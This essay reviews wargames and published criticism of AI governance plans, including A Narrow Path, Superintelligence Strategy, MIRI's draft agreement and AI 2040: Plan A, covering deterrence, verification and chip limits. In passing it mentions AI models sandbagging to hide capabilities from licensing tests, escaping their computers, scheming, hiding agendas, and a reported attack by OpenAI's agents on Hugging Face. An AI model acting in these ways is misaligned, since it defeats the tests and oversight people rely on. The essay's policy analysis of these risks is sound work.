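| AI Futures, Adler's session | 1 | AI progress at the pace of *AI 2027* | No |
| AI Futures, worried US | 1 | An American-led pause | Partly |
| AI Futures, worried China | 1 | A Chinese attempt to obtain a pause | No |

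At most one of these 69 games tested a published plan. That game assumed an unusually worried and competent US government, so it examined what might happen after the US adopted the plan, not whether the US would adopt it. A newer version of Intelligence Rising includes a chart of AI policies, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues' analysis excludes games that used it. Smith and colleagues say that in later exercises RAND may give players ready-made response plans to criticise, which would bring the series much closer to strategic red-teaming.

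There appears to be no published wargame of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), though someone may have run one privately. The proposal relies on the threat of sabotage, and Intelligence Rising provides indirect evidence that this threat may not stop a race. Its players did sabotage and attack leading projects, which makes the threat believable, but other players often raced ahead anyway. None of those teams had agreed on the rules of deterrence or announced in advance which actions would lead to sabotage. A proper test would include both, and would let players misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence.

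### What a game can support

A game can show that a move is available to an actor and that a reasonable person might choose it. If a planner claims that no government would attack a rival's AI project, a single game in which a well-informed player does so is a good reason to reconsider. The planner should then check outside the game whether the attack is feasible, because the facilitator may have allowed one that real forces could not carry out.

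Even in a single run, players can also notice a response that everyone else overlooked, as with the compromised telephone networks in the RAND exercise. A critic can assess that point without knowing how the game ended.

Confusion is also useful evidence, particularly when the players are the kind of people who would have to act. If senior officials can't agree whether an event is a crisis, a plan that tells them to act "in a crisis" probably needs a clearer trigger. Organisers still have to find out, ideally in the debrief, whether the problem itself or a badly written briefing caused the confusion.

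### Why a game can't give probabilities

The AI Futures sessions included too few games to show that a pause led by the US will probably work and one led by China will probably fail. Humans could win a single US-led game even if their chance of winning were only 20%. And if they had a 50% chance of winning whichever country led, the same pair of results would occur one time in four.

Repeating a wargame can show how its players tend to behave, but not how a real company would. Suppose teams in all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had reached a point where they could delay deployment for safety, and none did. If teams chose to delay in 7% of such games, the chance of seeing no delay in 43 independent games would be 0.93⁴³ ≈ 4%, so we could be fairly confident that delay is rare among people playing Intelligence Rising. We still wouldn't know how often a real company would delay with its own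 money, staff and reputation at stake. The 43 games also weren't fully independent, since the facilitators exchanged lessons and found many players through word of mouth.

The choice of players can bias the results. Intelligence Rising's players came mostly from Europe and North America, and five of its games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, which may show little more than how these players imagine China. Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

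The designers also decide which actors a game includes. Intelligence Rising had teams for established technology companies but none for start-ups, although its facilitators acknowledge that start-ups came to lead much of AI development. In the AI Futures game, the designers set the pace of AI progress, so the game provides no evidence about how likely fast progress is.

The starting date may matter as much as the rules. If the China game had begun three years before superintelligence instead of nine months, China could have made more chips, found allies or waited for a different US president. RAND sets its crises 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology have changed little. That is sensible for examining current preparations, but less informative about a plan such as Plan A, which has to last for a decade.

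Organisers can get more reliable results by comparing games that differ in only one respect. For example, they could randomly assign groups to play under a treaty with or without inspections. If players cheated much less often with inspections, this would be fair evidence that inspections affect the choices of people like them, but it wouldn't show how often states would cheat. RAND's two-hour format makes such comparisons practical, and organisers could run many more games with language models as players if the models behaved enough like people. Smith and colleagues already propose repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can quickly identify the attacker, to see how much that ability would help.

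## What did critics find in A Narrow Path and other published plans?

Very few wargames have asked players to carry out an AI transition plan, but critics have examined several plans in writing. The clearest organised example is a 2025 event where participants red-teamed *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's proposal for a 20-year ban on developing superintelligence. They found serious gaps, especially in how the plan would persuade governments to join and keep them from leaving. ControlAI does not appear to have revised the plan in response.

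### The policy sprint

Apart Research, an AI safety organisation that runs short research sprints, or hackathons, held this one with ControlAI in June 2025. Participants submitted their criticism as short research projects, and reviewers commented on them. Apart then gave at least one participant money and support to develop an entry further.

Most of the criticism concerned Phase 0 of the plan, which covers the 20-year ban. States would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from the computers they run on. Developers would have to show that their models were bounded and predictable, and get a licence for any model above a certain size. Independent national regulators would enforce these rules under an international treaty.

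Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed all six of the plan's policies. He found vague definitions, technically unsound rules about which capabilities AI systems are allowed to have, too few incentives for states to sign, an unfair licensing system and no preparation for rare, extreme events. He proposed oversight that starts with chip manufacturing, and a moratorium on general AI systems until researchers have better tools for analysing them. He conceded that even with these changes the plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

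The reviewer praised the entry for pointing out the lack of incentives and the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Sandbagging is a specific way the licensing system could fail. The criticism "lacks technical soundness", at least as worded in the summary, is too general for ControlAI to check or fix.

### Would the treaty work in China?

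Another participant examined in more depth how Phase 0 would work under China's one-party system, and argued that the plan makes four doubtful assumptions: that regulators will be independent, that local governments will enforce national rules, that companies' internal controls will work, and that the national government will continue to want to comply.

*A Narrow Path* calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. The participant doubts that a Chinese regulator could use such powers against the wishes of the Communist Party, a local government or a favoured company. China tried to regulate its power industry independently in the early 2000s and failed. It also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in campaigns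 that follow the Party's priorities. In the participant's scenario, a regulator first lets a company under-report one training run, then overlooks a rigged test, and eventually misses or tolerates a project close to superintelligence.

The entry also cites the Ant Group affair of 2020, in which the authorities halted the company's huge share sale just before its stock market debut. The case shows that Chinese regulators follow political leaders, but also that the state can quickly stop a powerful company when those leaders want it to. A dependent regulator is therefore a problem mainly if the leadership's support for the treaty weakens. The participant's proposed remedy fits this reading, since the treaty could require competence, transparency and outside inspection instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry has a similar arrangement, in which the International Atomic Energy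 Agency (IAEA) inspects sites alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries.

The evidence about local governments is stronger. Under China's 2013–2017 national plan to reduce air pollution, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local leaders gain from growth and investment, so they might also help a successful AI company get through inspections. The treaty needs cooperation from cloud providers and chip suppliers in many provinces, where local officials may want to protect them too. The participant suggests that international staff could observe local enforcement while providing equipment and training. This would be more diplomatic than saying openly that the treaty's members don't trust local officials.

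The participant imagines an AI company that trains several models, each below the licensing limit, partly on chips bought on the grey market. Its internal review board approves the paperwork, and the company then merges the models into a much more capable one. The entry cites Pinduoduo, a Chinese retailer whose internal oversight was too weak to stop its apps from exploiting flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with competitors.

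The merging scenario is the least convincing part of the entry. The participant calls the separate models "shards", but sharding normally means spreading one model across many chips. A regulator that counted all the computing power used for that model would still catch it. Training separate models and combining them into something far more capable would be different and harder. Two related points are more persuasive, though neither is specific to China. Chinese developers have built strong models with much less training compute than their Western rivals, and a model can perform better if it uses more computing power when answering questions, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

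The participant expects national incentives to be the biggest difficulty. China currently depends on foreign technology for the most advanced chips, so it would lose a lot by leaving the treaty. Once it can make enough of its own, it would lose less by leaving, as the US already would. *A Narrow Path* deals with states that break the agreement, but only in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. The participant wants incentives from the start, such as sanctions, access to markets and chips, prestigious roles in international research, and a promise to share the profits of safe advanced AI.

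These remedies conflict. To stop local officials from shielding companies, the participant would give the central government and the Party a larger role, perhaps through the Party committees already inside technology companies. But that makes the treaty depend even more on the national government, whose departure the participant fears most. The participant acknowledges this conflict but doesn't resolve it. The participant also warns against concluding that a treaty with China is impossible, since the US and its leading AI companies may now be the greater obstacle.

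Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, gave feedback on the entry, so the plan's owners knew of the findings. Most critics can't be sure of that. But there seems to be no published reply or revised treaty text addressing them. ControlAI's impact report for 2025 describes a different priority, briefing lawmakers on the risk of extinction. In two months, its staff increased the number they had briefed in Canada and Germany from about 50 to more than 100. ControlAI may reasonably see little urgency in redesigning inspections in Hebei while it is still trying to convince politicians that the danger exists.

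### An objection from outside the sprint

In October 2024, months before the sprint, a critic working alone questioned the plan's ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems. Under the ban, AI may not play "a major role" in AI research, but a programmer may use it for trivial functions or to correct typos.

The critic argued that nobody could draw this line in a useful place. A program that tries out many training settings can be trivial to write, yet it directly helps to improve a model. Programmers also ask AI tools to draft code they could have written more slowly themselves, and it isn't clear how much time a tool has to save before its contribution becomes major. A strict regulator would forbid ordinary programming. Companies would push hard for leniency because the rule affects their daily work, but a lenient regulator would forbid almost nothing.

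*A Narrow Path* anticipates part of the problem by giving examples of permitted help, but examples at the extremes don't settle the cases in between. The difficulty has probably grown since, as AI has come to do more of the programming. The critic also went further than the sprint participants, who tried to repair or strengthen the plan. The critic wanted to drop this condition and look for a less demanding plan based on testing whether developers can keep their models under control.

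### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage rather than an agreed ban. A rival might corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or physically damage a data centre. The Center for AI Safety likens this approach, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, to nuclear deterrence. The strategy also includes nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI, chips and secrets from rogue actors) and competitiveness, such as through investment in domestic chip manufacturing.

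The first problem with the comparison to nuclear weapons is that a bid for dominance may give less warning. A missile launch is a distinct event, but a bid for dominance may look like ordinary AI research until late. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large projects, of which five are real bids for dominance. It correctly flags 90% of the real bids and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects. If a state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit the wrong target. The state could wait for better evidence, but it might then act too late.

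The punishment is also milder, since a country whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project, while a country that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction. A government that thinks sabotage has a 60% chance of success still sees a 40% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Some governments might race ahead on those odds, as players often did in Intelligence Rising.

A harsher threat would deter more but make war more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors had at least foreseen the general danger. MIRI's researchers cite their paper, among others, for the warning that AI could weaken deterrence and encourage first strikes. Two parts of the strategy are also in tension. Good information security keeps criminals from stealing a model, but it also makes it harder for rival states to see what a project is doing, which deterrence requires.

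### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, November 2025) proposes an agreement that relies more on inspection than on threats. The US and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. If a state refused to stop a project, the coalition could move from sanctions to disrupting it.

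The draft avoids one of the problems in *A Narrow Path*. It would let the US and China each verify the other's compliance, so the agreement would depend less on an independent regulator inside China.

Scher and colleagues are unusually open about their proposed agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and companies and financial markets would lose money. The limit is below the estimated training compute of models already in public use, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ operations). They also concede that governments don't yet have the political will to sign, that covert state projects could defeat the agreement, and that a country might break out quickly because the chips would still exist. In an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had already acknowledged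 that verification is difficult, particularly telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The authors also admit that officials could abuse the power to monitor researchers and computing. They answer that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, might gain unrivalled power. But they also think developers are not on track to align one. If they are right, the main danger of the present course is extinction rather than dictatorship, which weakens their claim that it carries more authoritarian risk than the agreement. Their case for the agreement would still hold, since it rests mainly on the risk of extinction.

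Several assumptions lead Scher and colleagues to a stricter plan than most:

- Nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model, so the limit must be low and the halt must begin early.
- States will suspect one another of hiding chips, so the coalition has to find existing chips as well as track new ones.
- Aligning superintelligence may take decades, and AI systems capable of speeding up that research may themselves be too dangerous to rely on.
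- Better algorithms can replace computing power, so limiting chips without restricting research would fail.

Simple arithmetic can test the last assumption. The paper cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that rate continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² in three years. Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish that run in about 67 days. Today the same chips would need almost five years. After a little over four years, the run would fall below 10²² operations and need no approval.

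The plan therefore depends on the research ban, which critics of any kind should examine most closely. A Narrow Path says the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for new methods. These measures might expose a large programme, but a small group with a good idea would be much harder to find, and the plan itself warns that a major innovation could arrive suddenly.

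Outside objections have come largely from people who also want an international slowdown but prefer something closer to Plan A, in which research continues under control. One of them argues that an agreement lasting decades is likely to collapse, and reports that such regimes often broke down in wargames. If time is short, this critic argues, it should be used for as much safety research as possible, including research by AI systems more powerful than today's. MIRI's draft would prevent developers from building those systems and would slow some safety work on existing methods. The critic also thinks the draft lacks a good exit plan.

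The draft does give conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and agreement that its methods work. Defenders of a halt add that an international body could later approve gradual development, so a halt would not rule out Plan A's approach. Scher and colleagues also reject relying on AI to do the alignment research, because early systems may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem quickly. The two sides agree on many of the mechanisms but disagree about whether people can safely get useful work from more powerful AI and how long governments would keep an agreement.

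### What organising the criticism added

The table lists the main findings about *A Narrow Path* and MIRI's draft. No published change to either plan appears to credit any of these findings, though MIRI's draft already answered some of them.

| Finding | Who made it | Part of the plan | Had the authors foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese regulators won't be independent | Sprint participant | National enforcement | No |
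| Local officials will shield companies | Sprint participant | Inspections and reporting by cloud providers | No |
| Capable models will need less training compute | Sprint participant | Licensing limit | Unclear |
| States have too little reason to join or stay | Both sprint participants | Treaty incentives | Partly, in Phase 1 |
| Nobody can define a "major role" for AI in research | Critic working alone | Ban on AI improving AI | Partly, through examples |
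| The agreement may collapse before it has done its work | Supporter of a controlled slowdown | MIRI's halt of up to decades | Yes |
| A halt gives up safety research that needs stronger AI | Supporter of a controlled slowdown | MIRI's limits on training and research | Yes, and they rejected it |

The sprint's clearest advantage was attracting work that nobody else seems to have been doing. Applying studies of Chinese air pollution policy to an AI treaty takes time and specialist knowledge, and the participant who did this noted that experts on China rarely examine what could go wrong after a treaty is signed. The sprint provided a deadline, a reviewer, some funding and access to the plan's authors. It also encouraged participants to suggest repairs, and both did.

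Ordinary criticism questioned the plans' basic approach more than the sprint did. The sprint participants accepted ControlAI's aim of preventing superintelligence for 20 years, and Giftson wanted a broader moratorium. This may be because ControlAI co-hosted the event, which could have affected who entered. The critic working alone and the supporters of a controlled slowdown, who had no such host, challenged basic choices. The two sides in the debate over MIRI's draft could also reply to each other several times, which narrowed their disagreement in a way that a single round of entries could not.

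With so few cases, these differences may come from the individuals rather than the format. The most influential criticism may be private. Scher and colleagues thank Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose own plan differs from theirs, for feedback on earlier versions, but readers can't tell what he objected to or what changed as a result. An organiser could reduce this uncertainty by asking a plan's owners to publish a reply to each finding, saying whether they accept it and what they will change.

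## What did outside critics find in AI 2040: Plan A?

The AI Futures Project asked for criticism when it published Plan A in July 2026, and its authors publicly answered much of it within weeks. ControlAI seems never to have done the same for *A Narrow Path*. Plan A is therefore a useful example of open review, in which anyone can criticise a published plan and its owners reply publicly.

Critics found serious weaknesses in how the US and China would enforce their deal and settle disputes under it. The authors had foreseen many of these and changed their minds about a few points, but they appear to have revised the plan very little.

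### A slowdown that could make the next race faster

Plan A is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors ever faster. Its deal holds back new software while countries keep building data centres. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood, because if the deal collapsed and the race resumed, it would use far more computing power.

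In the plan's figures, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson cites the Plan A team's estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project later told Lawfare that his guess was three times faster. The table shows what each estimate implies for an explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030.

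| Deal collapses in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Length if tenfold compute means 5× speed | Length if it means 3× speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4½ days |

The shortest times for an intelligence explosion are probably too short because, as one reader objected, some research takes time however many chips a company has. Extra chips won't make a week-long experiment finish in an hour. But even an explosion lasting several weeks would leave governments little time to respond.

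Better algorithms, like more computing power, could drive an intelligence explosion. Plan A requires companies to publish their new algorithms, and the participating countries then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A company or country that cheated could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. Many more companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion. Each would have reason to fear that another might start first, which could tempt it to break the deal before anyone else did.

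How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without the deal. Davidson points out that if extinction is already 99% likely, a faster explosion can't make things much worse. If the risk is only 10%, and a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to remove.

### What the threat of destruction has to achieve

AI 2040: Plan A was written with this problem in mind, partly because Davidson had raised it when he commented on a draft. Its answer is mutually assured compute destruction. The plan places each country's new data centres within its rival's reach and makes the chips depend on encrypted "continue" messages from the rival.

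For this to work, a country has to detect cheating within days, or perhaps hours. Davidson doubts that inspectors could reliably catch a government with millions of expert-level AI systems looking for holes in the monitoring. The country then has to destroy the data centres before the cheating government can defend them or copy its best models elsewhere. This becomes harder once a third power catches up. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and the rest within America's, the US would have to rely on China to help stop a European project, and China might join the project instead.

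Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy a rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches an attack expects one in return. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would lose its own. But Plan A needs China to strike before the US has destroyed anything.

Suppose China's leaders are 60% sure that the US is cheating, and think that an uncontrolled race would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If they do nothing, they face a 12% risk. If they act, they are certain to lose their new data centres, and probably their chip factories and robots too, because a cheating country could use them to rebuild. Together, these would make up most of the physical economy by the late 2030s. China would also fall further behind the US. Davidson calculates from the plan's figures that China's computing power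 would drop from about half that of the US to a tenth, because the older chips that survive are mostly American.

Kokotajlo answered in the Lawfare interview that the deal could work without this fail-safe, but would be riskier. If the deal broke down, frightened governments might well fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and an agreed way to destroy them would be less likely to start a world war. This is a good reason to install the switches, but it doesn't show that a government would use them in time. Using them also wouldn't fully restore the world of 2030, as Kokotajlo suggested, because everyone would still know the published algorithms.

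Davidson suggests a possible fix: letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would also give AI systems control over much of the world's economy, which conflicts with the plan's main purpose of keeping humans in control of AI.

### Who decides what the deal forbids?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected that Plan A is incomplete because it has elaborate rules for revealing what each country is doing with its chips, but no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. The AI Futures Project replied to the critique.

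1a3orn cites as evidence an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks done before a model's release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to the ban. In general, the countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, and those with more bargaining power get more weight.

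1a3orn objected that Plan A asks each government to put its economy at its rival's mercy without saying what happens between a disagreement and mutual destruction. "Is the plan to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis?" 1a3orn asked. Agreements between states usually narrow what the parties have to fight over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling disputes that is supposed to give different results from a contest of strength. 1a3orn also suspected that Plan A's omission was deliberate, since a procedure that suits the US would tend not to suit China, and neither power would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

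The authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and still preferred their choice. They would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. Until then, they thought case-by-case bargaining with full information was better than the current situation.

They are probably right about that, but the reply doesn't address 1a3orn's point that governments may refuse to sign. In a further response, 1a3orn wrote that a country could use the power of destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, China might decide that it would suffer less than the US from losing its chips, or it might fear an erratic American president. 1a3orn also pointed out that warnings could be unclear, a problem that also weakens deterrence by sabotage. The only sign of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts who disagree.

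Another critic developed the last point. Someone has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or a sign of a secret project, and whether a company's safety argument is sound or wishful. In many of the failures that AI 2040: Plan A describes, the monitoring works but officials explain the warning away. The critic proposed a code of conduct that requires leaders to tell the truth and repair their mistakes. This remedy seems weak, because the leaders most likely to ignore a warning are also likely to ignore the code. The critic's diagnosis is much stronger, and it applies to any plan that relies on inspections.

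A participant in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion made a similar complaint that would be easier to act on. The plan calls for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of chips are accounted for, but it sets no numerical target for how often people can trick an AI system into ignoring its safety training, or for how much secret research a cheater could hide in traffic that inspectors consider innocent.

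### China's motives and everyone's privacy

Plan A expects China to want a deal because it is behind. 1a3orn was less sure that China would fall further behind, or would believe that it had. The US leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, robots, power plants and many other industries. The authors conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but argued that the US would then have more. 1a3orn accepted this.

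In the launch discussion, another critic pointed out that the scenario gives the US president, Congress and the AI companies separate interests but treats China as a single actor. A deal could make ordinary Chinese people much richer and still reduce the power of Xi and his circle, who would have to approve it. The reply was that those leaders would be in greater danger if they lost a race to superintelligence. This may be true, but it again assumes that they share the scenario's view of the race.

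1a3orn's last main objection concerned surveillance. Most of the economy would run on AI in data centres that governments monitor. At most 100,000 of the world's chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) would come with a guarantee that companies won't keep records of customers' conversations. Up to 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have no guarantee. At those limits, about one chip in a million would have the full guarantee. The deal has no penalty for a government that drops these protections.

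The authors replied that surveillance would be worse under the plans that involve racing, because fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI. They also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well if it allowed much more private computing and dropped its ban on new open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. These were substantial concessions, though the reply's author said it was written quickly and late at night.

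### Slowing chips or slowing ideas

Several critics thought Plan A slows down the wrong thing. It lets computing power grow and tries to restrain algorithms. Its reasons are that governments can destroy chips but can't make researchers forget an algorithm, and that secret projects can copy ideas more easily than data centres. Large models that reason in readable text are also easier to check than smaller, cleverer ones that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read.

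Davidson leans towards starting instead with a freeze on chip production while letting software improve slowly. His best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. If readable reasoning turned out to be essential, governments could build more data centres. If they built the data centres first and then found they couldn't verify or destroy them quickly enough, they would have to scrap some of the most valuable property in the world.

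One participant in the launch discussion went further, proposing that the US, China and their allies destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. Even if the deal then failed, rebuilding might take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate again. The authors said that this might be as good as Plan A or better. They worried most about a hidden project with 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage in a world full of data centres but perhaps a large one in a world without them. The participant replied that chips wear out in about five years, and that a secret AI would have no robot factories to take over.

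The same participant criticised Plan A's approach using the group's own method, a short scenario. In it, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the method also makes it smarter. The responsible US agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry that an ocean data centre is harming fish. By the time the agency raises the matter with India, companies in Europe and the US have copied the method. Later tests suggest that it makes AI systems more likely to scheme, so the president has to threaten other leaders over a slight rise in a technical score. The participant doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way.

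The story is partly a joke, but it shows that regulators have to notice a dangerous method before their leaders can argue about it, a step that the episode with Xi leaves out.

Another critic feared that free publication would lead researchers to an algorithm so efficient that it could produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres useless. This critic wanted to restrict AI research to people with security clearances, punish them for sharing it, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

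The authors replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though they were open to stricter rules if governments were willing to impose them. Another participant found a flaw in the secrecy proposal. Once officials from both countries had seen such an algorithm, either government could run it in secret, and the deal would be no more stable than before. The critic who had proposed secrecy accepted that it would only delay the problem.

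The plan's defenders expect most algorithmic progress to depend on large amounts of computing power, which would make a breakthrough on modest hardware unlikely. Plan A also predicts that publication will slow research, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries their competitors can use. But a participant in the discussion said that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has since conceded in a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators. That concession makes the story about the Indian company more damaging.

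### Richard Ngo and the race with China

Richard Ngo helped the authors improve the plan before publication, then criticised its framing in an essay, *Selective Optimism*. He complained that readers can't separate the plan's advice from its forecasts, and objected to its emphasis on a race with China. According to Zvi, Ngo also wanted a slower handover to AI, which the authors would prefer too, and recommended removing the dates so that readers would not fixate on 2040.

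Ngo worries that Plan A may strengthen the idea of an AI race, which it is meant to defeat. If racing would probably end with everyone losing control of AI, then neither country can win, and it might be better to say so than to offer terms for ending the race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the group had used the language of a race because policymakers in Washington already think that way, but he said of Ngo, "maybe he's right".

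Neither man has evidence about how officials respond to the two framings. Unlike most disagreements about Plan A, this one would be fairly easy to investigate. Researchers could give congressional staff different versions of the argument and compare their reactions.

### The dispute with Séb Krier

The least productive exchange was with Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. He made nine objections, including that the plan gave governments dangerous powers, relied on implausibly fast economic growth, left too little room for trial and error, and showed how alike people in AI safety think. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* begins by accusing him of seriously misrepresenting its authors.

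Some of the accusations that Krier misrepresented Plan A seem fair. He quoted its remark that no central planner has authority over AI worldwide as if it were a complaint. Plan A treats this as a limit that any plan has to accept, and it doesn't propose creating such a planner. Krier also suggested that Plan A allowed for only three possible outcomes of advanced AI, all bad, though its purpose is to bring about a better one.

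Other supposed misrepresentations were differences of judgement. The authors say that Plan A allows more experimentation because it gives society ten extra years. Krier could understand this and still think that compulsory publication and limits on computing commit governments to too much at the start. He wrote of "de facto" nationalisation, and the authors replied that companies would stay private. But heavy regulation can take away much of an owner's control without changing ownership. Several readers made this kind of criticism, and one asked the authors to mark which quotations were misrepresentations and which were disagreements. The authors replied that all were misleading to some degree and that they probably wouldn't spend more time on it.

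The authors conceded in their response that they disliked their own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion. In the comments, one of them also accepted that more government involvement in AI would be a real drawback if governments handled it badly.

The most useful correction came after a reader questioned the claim in "AI 2040: Plan A" that publishing training code and data would help outsiders detect a hidden agenda in an AI system more than publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The reader preferred the weights because more of the existing methods for examining models require them. An author then admitted that the passage was somewhat misleading, because most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AI systems could fully inspect. The public could therefore check less than the name "total research transparency" suggests.

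### What the authors changed

The table summarises the main findings, including two small ones that led to a correction or a promise of one.

| Finding | Part of the plan | Foreseen by the authors? | Their reply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the deal collapses, the race will be faster and have more competitors | Growth of computing power, published algorithms | Yes, after comments on a draft | Destroy the new data centres | None known |
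| A government may not carry out the destruction | Mutually assured compute destruction | Unclear | Agreed destruction is safer than a missile war | None known |
| The deal has no procedure for deciding what to ban | International decisions | Yes | Bargaining with full information beats the present | None known |
| Privacy has little protection | Monitoring of data centres | Partly | Other plans are worse, and more private computing would be acceptable | None known |
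| Officials may explain evidence away | Inspections and safety arguments | Yes | No direct reply known | None known |
| Open research may produce an algorithm that needs few chips | Published algorithms | Partly | Regulators would slow algorithms, and secrecy has costs | None known |
| Limiting chips would work better | Choice of what to slow | Yes, as an alternative plan | It may be as good as Plan A | None known |
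| Talk of a race encourages racing | Framing | Yes | Policymakers already think this way, but Ngo may be right | None known |
| Serious US regulation comes too late | Order of steps | Partly | Kokotajlo agrees | He changed his view, but apparently not the scenario |
| The plan doesn't credit an earlier deterrence proposal | Mutually assured compute destruction | A critic raised it before publication | This was an oversight | Footnote promised |
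| Readers will misunderstand the "employment rate" | Statistics beside the story | No | Accepted | Explanatory note added |

The complaint about credit came from a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which had proposed deterrence before Plan A did. The complaint about employment came from a reader who thought a figure of 62% for 2027 meant that 38% of workers were unemployed, which would be a catastrophe. The figure was the share of everyone of working age who had a job. A note explaining this is the only change to the published document that the discussion confirms.

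Kokotajlo's largest revision is that he would now prefer the US to regulate its own companies before approaching China. In the scenario, Congress passes only minor reforms, such as an AI transparency law, before the deal. He told Lawfare that many Americans want regulation regardless of what China does. A revised scenario would have to show how Congress passes stronger rules, and this would also fill part of the gap Friedman found in the plan's treatment of domestic politics.

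Kokotajlo had also raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. His interviewer linked this to the July attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 AI company employees said that governments should be able to slow AI development. He therefore seems to have changed his estimates more in response to events than to any critic.

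### How well open review worked

Plan A was detailed enough for critics to make specific objections. Because it gave yearly growth rates for computing power, Davidson could calculate how much faster an explosion would be. 1a3orn could point to a particular telephone call and ask what rule governed it. Neither could have done this if the plan had only recommended "international coordination on compute." The exchanges also lasted long enough for people to change their positions, as 1a3orn did about China's motives.

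The replies showed how much of the plan its authors consider essential, which the plan itself had left unclear. Kokotajlo said that the deal could go ahead without mutually assured compute destruction. Another author said the same of the ban on open-weight models. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, wrote that total research transparency wasn't essential either, although Kokotajlo had called it "in some sense, the foundation of the deal". Flexibility is useful in a plan, but it also lets authors answer an objection to any one part by saying that they could do without it. Davidson's argument suggests that they can't safely remove the fail-safe while keeping the growth in computing power. The authors could help future critics by listing which parts they can drop and which others would then have to change.

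Much of the wider public response barely addressed these details. Zvi expected most people to reduce the plan to a few sentences, such as "slow down AI" and "make a deal with China", and many did. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok criticised it as another call to pause and work out what to do. Larsen replied that the plan recommends advancing quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and only then pausing, and asked whether Tabarrok had read it. Tabarrok answered, with some justification, that the plan's first recommendation is to buy time. The plan's length makes such misunderstandings likely, and most readers will never see them corrected.

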